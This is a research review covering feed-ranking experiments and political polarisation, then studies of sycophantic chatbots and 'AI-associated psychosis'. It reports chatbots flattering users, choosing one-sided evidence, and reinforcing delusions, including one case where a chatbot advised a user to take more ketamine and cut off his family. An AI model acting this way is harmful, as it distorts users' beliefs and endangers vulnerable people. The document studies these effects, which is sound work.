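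However, no participant switched ranking on for seven weeks and then off again. Those who switched it off had mostly used it for much longer, and they were younger, less educated and less interested in hard news than those who had preferred the chronological feed. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that they could not measure every relevant trait, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to political posts. A direct test would be to move one group from the chronological feed to the ranked feed and back, then check whether those who had followed new accounts kept their new opinions longer than the others.

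If the explanation is right, a company cannot undo the effects of its ranking just by changing it. If Plaza lowered its reply weight, Dana would still follow every account she had followed while the weight was high. The explanation would also show why quitting a platform can reduce polarisation when changing its feed does not. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Deactivation cuts users off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm.

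### The 2020 election experiments

Academics who worked with Meta during the 2020 American election had already run larger trials of this kind. Guess and colleagues (2023) compared ranked and chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The chronological feed considerably changed the amount of political content, and people used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists related trials in which removing reshared posts from the feed, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources or taking away political adverts did not affect polarisation.

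The dispute over these trials is about what the ordinary feed looked like at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to show people less untrustworthy news, and that the changes overlapped with the experiment. Suppose a ranked feed normally contains 10 untrustworthy stories per thousand posts and a chronological feed contains 6. If the temporary changes reduced the ranked feed's count to 6, a trial in those weeks would find no effect, although the same trial in a normal month might have found one.

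The experiment is still valid despite this objection, because random assignment ensured a fair comparison between the chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running at the time. But the objection limits the conclusion to an unusual few months, and readers who applied the findings to Facebook's algorithm in general went too far. Gauthier and colleagues note the same risk for any study of a live platform, since a company can change its algorithm partway through without telling the researchers.

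The Meta trial might have found no effect on political attitudes even without Meta's temporary changes. Gauthier and colleagues also found none when they switched ranking off on X in 2023, which was not a presidential election year. Most people in the Meta trial had presumably used the ranked feed for years and had built up their lists of friends and pages with its help. A trial that only switches ranking off cannot detect an effect that occurred when people first used the ranked feed.

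### How all of the results can be true

The experiments changed different things, so a null result in one does not contradict a positive result in another.

| Experiment | Platform | What changed | Length | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking switched off | Up to 3 months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | Opinions moved right when switched on; no change in affective polarisation |
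| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved within the ranked feed | 7 days, after 3 days of baseline | Feelings towards the other party moved by 2 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees |

The sharpest apparent conflict is between the two experiments on X. Piccardi and colleagues changed one feature of the feed, moving hostile posts down, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%, from 10.6 posts in every hundred to about one. Gauthier and colleagues changed many features at once, but probably changed exposure to hostile posts much less, because a chronological feed contains them too. If the chronological feed had 8 hostile posts per hundred (an invented figure), switching to the ranked feed would add 2.6, about a quarter of the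 change that Piccardi and colleagues produced. A proportional effect would be about half a degree.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small. Their P value for affective polarisation and party loyalty implies a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations either way, or one degree if thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees. The estimate is still precise enough to exclude a large effect of X's ranking on partisan feelings over seven weeks.

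This account depends on feelings changing in proportion to the number of hostile posts people see, but Piccardi and colleagues' results do not fit that pattern well. Adding hostile posts increased exposure by only 23%, yet cooled feelings about as much as cutting it by 91% warmed them. The added posts were among the most hostile available, so each one may have had a larger effect. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the two effects could differ considerably.

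Opinions and feelings may also respond to different material. After reading many activists' posts, a user can conclude that prosecutors are treating Trump unfairly without thinking any worse of Democrats as people. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and partisan dislike are more rigid than views on current events, and that shifting them therefore takes either time or a more targeted intervention.

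Longer exposure alone does not seem to produce large effects. In the longest of the experiments, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two reordered posts by qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Two replaced some political posts, one with posts that defy party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

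Taken together, the alternatives reduced the index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and the gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. Only two had a significant effect on their own, the one that ranked outrage lower and the one that added news. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees from Piccardi and colleagues' earlier, shorter experiment, but the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party, not in the gap between the two ratings. Part of the gap closed in the longer experiment because participants grew cooler towards their own party.

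There are reasons to treat this small effect with care. The team tested ten main outcomes, so chance alone would yield one significant result in every two such studies. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though dropout did not differ between the groups. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also found no effect on answers to the questions that the extension placed inside feeds, where Piccardi and colleagues had found their strongest effects. However, all five rankings moved the index in the same direction, which supports the result. The rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, so warmer feelings may do little by themselves to protect democracy.

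Ranking may have a larger effect on how hostile other people seem. In an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election, researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to different rankings on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that a feed ranked by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People given the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, which could make such posts seem more acceptable than they are. These changes are closest to a rise in perceived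 polarisation, which can occur without a rise in other kinds. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' feed only imitated those of X and Meta.

None of these experiments changed the feed for every user of a platform. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger benefits, because journalists and politicians would adapt to a ranking that favours constructive posts. But they might also learn to write divisive posts that the classifier scores as constructive. For example, a writer who knew that the algorithm rewards compassion could describe the victims of the other party's policies in moving detail and make readers hate that party more than an insult would.

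### Whether a less hostile feed loses users

If hostile posts kept people on a platform, a company that removed them would lose users to its rivals, and competition would help to explain why feeds contain so many. Ranking itself does hold users' attention. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching ranking on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD (0.03 to 0.25). Switching it off lowered the index by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance (−0.12 to 0.01).

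Hostility is only one part of what ranking promotes, and its value to a platform is much less certain. The preprint by Piccardi and colleagues reports that moving hostile posts had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but an effect may still exist. Participants reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw when the extension moved hostile posts down, compared with 0.74% in the control group. When it added hostile posts, they reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in the corresponding control group. Rates of liking followed the same pattern. With 1,256 participants, the study was too small to distinguish such differences from chance, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would care about far smaller ones.

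In the larger experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) per person per day on Facebook and by 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A product team that had to increase time on the site would have rejected the new rankings at Facebook and adopted them at X. The researchers do not know why the platforms differed. The result for X counts somewhat against the claim that competition forces companies to show hostile posts, because X could apparently have increased time on the site slightly by showing fewer.

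Users with the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. This was mainly due to two rankings, one that added news and one that challenged stereotypes. Both replaced posts that users might have valued with posts from unfamiliar accounts. On Bluesky, by contrast, people with a feed that limited the influence of the most extreme and most prolific users enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement-ranked feed did.

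## Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot writes each reply for one person, who has often just revealed which side they are on, whereas a social media feed can only rearrange posts that other people have written. If agreeable replies make people more extreme and also bring them back, companies competing for users have a reason to supply such replies. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results on both effects.

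### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 accounts of quarrels from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the author behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. They calculated the share of replies taking a clear position that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

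The headline result of a study in *Science* is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. In the requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the models reportedly endorsed 48% more. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which implies that the models endorsed about 87%. A relative increase would put them at 58%.

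The results on quarrels are weaker evidence than they appear. The models sided with the author in 51% of the quarrels. Human readers did so in none, because Cheng and colleagues had picked only quarrels in which readers blamed the author. A model answering at random would have sided with the author about half the time. The requests for advice allow a fairer comparison, though a typical model took a clear position in only 885 of its 3,027 replies.

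Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoid the coin-toss problem by sending each question twice, from users leaning in opposite directions. They tried this on 54 models from eight companies, in addition to the two in their main experiment. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. So chatbots tend to agree with their users, and the dispute is about how this affects people.

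### Political opinions after a short conversation

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, using four language models. The topics included gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Participants first stated their views, such as how much they supported gun control, and how certain they were. They then had a brief conversation with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to validate the participant's views and others to challenge them, and gave the rest neither instruction.

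According to the researchers' abstract, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports instead that disagreeable chatbots lowered enjoyment without reducing extremity. The abstract is the better authority, but the effect may not have appeared in every experiment, since Conlon and Schwardmann write that the instructed chatbots shifted attitudes only "sometimes". They also report that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, which is more relevant to concerns about the products people actually use than the finding about instructed chatbots.

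Voters' attitudes can become more extreme without the parties moving further apart. In the invented hospital surveys, voters became more extreme while the party averages stayed 3 points apart. Greater certainty about gun control also doesn't necessarily make people dislike those who disagree.

Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. They also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which suggests that few discounted the chatbots' agreement. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more likely to rate themselves above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. The study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

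### Quarrels with friends and family

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or took the forum's view that they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI system had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

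The table gives the difference between approval and disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
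| Likelihood of returning to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval had a smaller effect on people's own quarrels, perhaps because they knew much more about these than they could learn from a short text. The 95% interval for the effect on willingness to repair the relationship (−0.75 to −0.22) still excludes zero. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

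Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so these figures do not show that approval made anyone worse than they would have been without advice. They found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the comparison model as critical but polite. In the third experiment, people's belief that they were in the right averaged about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If the average would have been 5.2 without any conversation, the critical chatbot accounts for the whole difference. Even then, approval could do harm if people consulted a chatbot instead of a candid friend.

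The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A chatbot could omit the other side's reasons from a political answer in the same way, but these experiments covered only personal quarrels. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately chose ambiguous, low-stakes quarrels for the live chats.

Most of these studies measure the effect of one conversation, but *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a working paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes an experiment that lasted three weeks. The paper covers five experiments with 3,075 people. It reports that sycophantic AI gives people immediate emotional support, and that dealing with other people comes to seem harder and less satisfying over time.

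### How true examples can mislead

An agreeable chatbot could distort people's beliefs without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this could happen even to a user who reasons perfectly. They model the user as a Bayesian, someone who updates the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicts the evidence. An unbiased source draws its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic source draws them from p(d | h\*), the distribution of examples d expected if the user's guess h\* were true.

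Suppose that Dana, the user in the hospital dispute, suspects that mergers usually go badly. She considers two hypotheses equally likely: that 80% of mergers go badly, and that 50% do. The second is correct. She asks for ten examples of mergers. Each bad merger is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so she multiplies her odds on the first, which start at 1, by 1.6. For each good merger, she multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

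- A random selection contains about 5 bad mergers and 5 good ones. Her odds become 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ = 0.11, and her confidence in her suspicion falls from 50% to 10%.
- A selection that fits her suspicion contains about 8 bad mergers and 2 good ones. Her odds become 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.9, and her confidence rises to 87%.

Every example is true and Dana's arithmetic is correct. Her only mistake is to treat the second selection as random.

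A neighbour who tells the chatbot that half of all mergers go badly would get 5 bad examples and 5 good ones, and would be only 10% confident in Dana's theory. Batista and Griffiths prove that if the share of people starting with each guess matches what the initial evidence warrants, the average belief across all of them does not change. Individuals become surer of different things, but the group learns nothing. A survey that tracked only average opinion would therefore miss the effect.

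To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a number game with GPT-5.1. The players had to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, players saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the second and third sequences.

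| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's guess (for example 8-10-12) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the player's guess (for example 2-8-14) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm the player's guess. Players who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. More of them dropped out (16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed). But even if every dropout had failed, about a quarter of the group would have found the rule.

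The evidence for the benefit of contradiction is weaker. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could be due to chance, and the difference between 5.9% and 14.1% is significant only in a one-sided test. Batista and Griffiths also warn that the game was abstract and had low stakes. People may defend a political belief that is part of their identity against examples that would make them drop a guess about numbers. The experiment does establish that an ordinary chatbot can raise confidence in a wrong answer while supplying only valid examples.

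### Thirty decisions, with and without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions in their experiment, drawn at random from a set of thirty. For example, they divided money between savings and shares, estimated a tax bill, or chose how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions had real money at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from earlier economics research, so they could not pick ones that would favour a particular result.

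Participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards giving "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a conversation with a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or a conversation with a more sycophantic version. The sycophantic version differed only in having an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes, and participants then made their final choice.

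Conlon and Schwardmann use "polarisation" to mean the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. This gap shows whether advice pushes people further in the direction they already leaned. It is different from issue polarisation between parties and from affective polarisation.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | None given | 62% | 77% |
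| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 SD | 0.81 SD | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot mostly gave people arguments for what they already wanted to do, yet it narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a fifth, with both moving by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was at least marginally significant in 10 of those. Only one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee, showed a marginally significant widening. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect compared with no chat, so the added sycophancy pushed people apart only enough to cancel the benefit of the advice.

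Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap. Only six predicted both that a sycophantic chatbot would narrow the gap and that more sycophancy would counteract the narrowing.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something useful. Someone who leans towards giving money away has probably overlooked the reasons not to, so one opposing argument may count for more than two familiar supporting ones. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version increased people's certainty by more than the ordinary chatbot did but seems to have reduced their errors by less, which resembles the result of the number game.

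Some of the narrowing may be an artefact, because three tasks offered only two options, and random changes of mind in such tasks bring the groups closer together. When the researchers replaced the choices in those tasks with ratings of certainty, the overall effect shrank by about a third, to 0.13 SD, but remained significant. The conditions also favoured learning, because participants had to talk for at least two and a half minutes and could earn a bonus for staying on topic. In ordinary use, someone who wants reassurance can stop reading as soon as the chatbot agrees with them.

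Other research supports the idea that AI advice can improve decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on four common errors of judgement, such as continuing with a project because of money already spent. AI advice could reduce these errors, depending on the error and how the advice was presented. But a chatbot with different instructions can make decisions much worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund reduced them by almost 30.

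### Why the experiments disagree

The findings conflict partly because each team made different comparisons, and accurate comparisons of the same results can lead to different conclusions. Suppose people's attitude extremity averages 60 on a 100-point scale without a conversation, 58 after an ordinary chatbot, 62 after a sycophantic one and 53 after a disagreeable one. A researcher who compares the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots finds a difference of 9 points and concludes that flattery is dangerous. Another compares the sycophantic chatbot with no conversation and finds a difference of only 2 points. A third compares the ordinary chatbot with no conversation, finds a 2-point reduction and concludes that AI moderates opinion.

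The published results fit this pattern fairly well. The large effects in Cheng and colleagues' work come from comparing approval with disapproval. When an ordinary chatbot was compared with no intervention, political attitudes did not change and choices became less extreme. In the number game, the unmodified chatbot did badly compared with better ways of choosing evidence. This seems to be an exception, but Batista and Griffiths did not include a group that received no new evidence.

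The topic probably matters too. One of the thirty decisions was how many hours to spend training two imaginary horses. Most participants had never considered this, so a chatbot could easily raise a point that was new to them. People with firm views on abortion have heard the main arguments on both sides, and two more sentences may add little. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity is involved. The most direct test would be to give the same participants the same chatbots for both kinds of question, but no one has done this yet.

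The studies largely agree that a chatbot's influence depends more on the evidence it presents than on its tone. Rathje and colleagues attribute the rise in extremity and certainty to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of a chatbot's effect on choices, and flattery the worst. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt. Batista and Griffiths also tested a chatbot told to praise players enthusiastically but not told which sequences to show. With this chatbot, 11.8% of players found the rule, no worse than with the unmodified one. A polite chatbot that leaves out half the evidence may therefore do more harm than a flattering one that includes it, although users can more easily notice and complain about the flattery.

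### Whether users want more agreement

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because people trust and return to the chatbots that validate them. In their third experiment, participants were 13% more likely to say they would return to the approving chatbot. But the experiment compared it only with a chatbot that told participants they were in the wrong, a product few companies would consider selling.

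Conlon and Schwardmann tested a more realistic choice, between the usual amount of agreement and more of it. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a difference that could be due to chance. These differences are tiny, but they give a company no reason to add flattery. Participants cared more about the model's quality, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. Among the models Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, sycophancy had not clearly increased since 2024.

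Both results make sense if people like agreement up to a point and chatbots are already near that point. Competition would then keep sycophancy at roughly its present level. However, ratings after a three-minute conversation may not reliably predict what people do over several weeks. In OpenAI's A/B test before the April 2025 update, users reportedly returned more often to the version that the company later withdrew for being too flattering.

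If people enjoy chatbots for their validation and become more extreme because of one-sided facts, a company could keep the validation and drop the one-sided facts. A chatbot could tell Dana that her worry about longer ambulance journeys is reasonable, then explain that the merged hospital would have a surgeon on duty at night. Another could express the same sympathy but leave out the surgeon. Dana might enjoy both replies equally, and a company that measured only ratings and return visits could not tell which reply had informed her.

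## False beliefs that grow during long chatbot conversations

The experiments on agreeable chatbots mostly measured the effect of a few minutes' conversation. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, talked to a chatbot for weeks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts his case from press reports. He began using the chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and came to believe that he was "trapped in a false universe". On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He survived, but his delusion continued even after he began to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him. Ketamine can itself cause hallucinations and a sense of detachment from reality, so nobody can say how far his delusion would have gone without the drug.

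In a delusional spiral, confidence in a false belief grows over a conversation as the user and chatbot reinforce each other. The chatbot takes in the user's mistaken statement and agrees with it, and the user then treats that agreement as evidence. This feedback loop needs only one person and one chatbot, and it can happen without any retraining.

Newspapers often call the result "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) instead uses "AI-associated psychosis", because that term doesn't imply that the chatbot caused the illness. The paper lists three common themes in users' false beliefs: that they have had a spiritual awakening or discovered a hidden truth about reality, that the AI is conscious or godlike, and that the chatbot returns their romantic love.

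### Ten agreements that contain no information

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 1% chance that a hospital merger is a cover for selling patients' records. She mentions it to a chatbot, which replies that she may be right. Dana assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, so each agreement doubles her odds, which start at 1 to 99. After five agreements she is 24% confident, after seven 56%, and after ten 91%.

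If the chatbot agrees with everything, it would have given the same ten replies even if the suspicion were false. The correct multiplier is therefore 1, and Dana should still consider the suspicion 1% likely.

A more cautious user takes longer to become convinced of a false suspicion. If Dana thought the chatbot was only 1.2 times as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, ten agreements would raise her confidence to just 6%, but fifty would raise it to 99%. A long enough conversation can therefore convince her even if she trusts the chatbot only a little.

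### A simulated user and a flattering chatbot

Chandra and colleagues built a model in which the user reasons perfectly from what she is told. The question has two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and one of them is false. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 30% confident in the false answer, she has a 30% chance of stating that one.
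2. The chatbot privately draws two facts about the question. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot replies. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
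4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were always impartial. Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5.

The user starts out 50% confident in the false answer. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if her confidence reaches 99% within 100 rounds, which takes twelve more misleading replies than correct ones. The chatbot only supports whatever she said last and has no plan to persuade her of anything.

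Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), spirals were very rare. The simulation's settings imply that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations, all because of an unlucky run of facts. Spirals were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they occurred in half of the conversations. A chatbot that made random claims instead of agreeable ones also caused spirals, but fewer, so agreement adds a danger beyond that of false information. As a rough guide to real products, they cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50–70% of the time.

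The table gives the chance that a reply misleads the user, calculated from the model's settings.

| Chatbot | User has just stated the false answer | User has just stated the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, may invent facts | 100% | 0% |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% |

A user talking to the chatbot that may invent facts moves towards or away from the truth depending on how confident she already is in the false answer. Above 50% confidence, she states the false answer more often than not, so most replies push her further from the truth, while below 50% most replies push her towards the truth. The simulated users ended up nearly certain of either the truth or the falsehood.

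### Why honest chatbots and wary users are still at risk

Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common, but they still became more frequent as π rose. The last row of the table explains both results. A truthful flatterer sometimes has no fact that supports the user's mistake, so on average its replies strengthen her false belief only once she is more than about 71% confident in it. An unlucky run of facts can raise her confidence past that point, after which the chatbot usually has a true but misleading fact to offer. In the number game described earlier, valid examples raised players' confidence in wrong rules in much the same way.

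Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often, so she estimates π from its replies while she considers the question. Spirals became much rarer at every value of π, but remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. In that range, many replies are informative, so a sensible user should listen to them, but she then also accepts some flattery as evidence. From 0.6 upwards, the rate of spirals fell because constant agreement is easy to detect.

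For a user who knew about sycophancy, the chatbot restricted to true facts was more dangerous than the one that could make things up, so combining the two protections was worse than relying on the user's knowledge alone. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to notice when a chatbot selects true facts than when it invents false ones.

The paper describes the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This goes too far, because the simulated user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult, and a real person who ignored the chatbot would do better than she does. Her starting confidence also matters. If she began at 1% and stated the false answer only 1% of the time, a flattering chatbot would nearly always agree that it was false. Dana's confidence rose because she kept raising a suspicion she hardly believed, as worried people often do.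 The model therefore fits a disputed question such as vaccine safety better than it fits the belief that the universe is fake.

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* calls the mechanism plausible but notes that the model can't show how often spirals happen to real people.

### What the counts measure

The largest figure comes from OpenAI. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, the company analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert this to 560,000 people. The figure suggests how many people talk to ChatGPT while they may be seriously unwell, but not how many became unwell because of it. If one adult in a thousand were in that condition in any week (a rate invented for illustration), 800 million users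 would include 800,000 such people even if chatbots had no effect.

The estimate also comes too late to show whether the rate fell when the model changed, which would be the most useful thing to know. In the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT was at its most flattering, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so there is no figure from those months to compare.

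The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Chandra and colleagues write that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had collected almost 300 cases by late 2025. They add that reports link serious spirals to at least 14 deaths. These collections show that such episodes happen, and the transcripts show what the chatbot wrote as they developed. But the collections can't show how common the episodes are. Journalists look for striking stories, and people join the support group because they already blame a chatbot. Someone who still believes the delusion has no reason to join. The totals can't be added together either, since some people may appear in both.

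Hospital records let researchers estimate what share of patients are affected. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026) covers 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A search of clinical notes from December 2022 to April 2026 found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. An earlier Danish search of psychiatrists' notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026).

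The Vanderbilt figure is probably too low, because a case counted only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot use and recorded it. Bergson and colleagues say the figure converges with OpenAI's estimate, but the similarity means little because the Vanderbilt figure is the share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of ChatGPT users in one week.

### Whether the illness came first

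Many of these people might have developed the same delusions without a chatbot. The sceptical commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radio, television or websites were sending them personal messages. Chatbots continue this pattern. The commentary does accept that a chatbot is hazardous if it goes along with a delusion, because good treatment combines support with gentle confrontation.

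Some case reports support the sceptics. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed he was receiving coded messages about a "mission" from online media. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication before he began spending most evenings alone with an AI system, so the chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have made it harder to treat. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), the chatbot appeared to reinforce a man's delusions and contradict medical advice, but Shah and Morrin attribute the episode itself to a substance.

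The Vanderbilt records partly support this. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in 3 previously healthy people. In 6 others, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion.

Yet 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless uses such as looking up recipes. So most had a psychiatric history, but not of psychosis. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possibility is that clinicians ask new patients more about their recent habits. The timing is also inconclusive. The notes recorded 24 of the 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period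 covers more than half of the study, and ChatGPT gained many users during it.

A chatbot can still do harm when the user has a history of mental illness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts, and that neither is enough alone. Many people may be vulnerable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5–15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking, and most of these people presumably have no diagnosis from which they or the company could learn of the risk.

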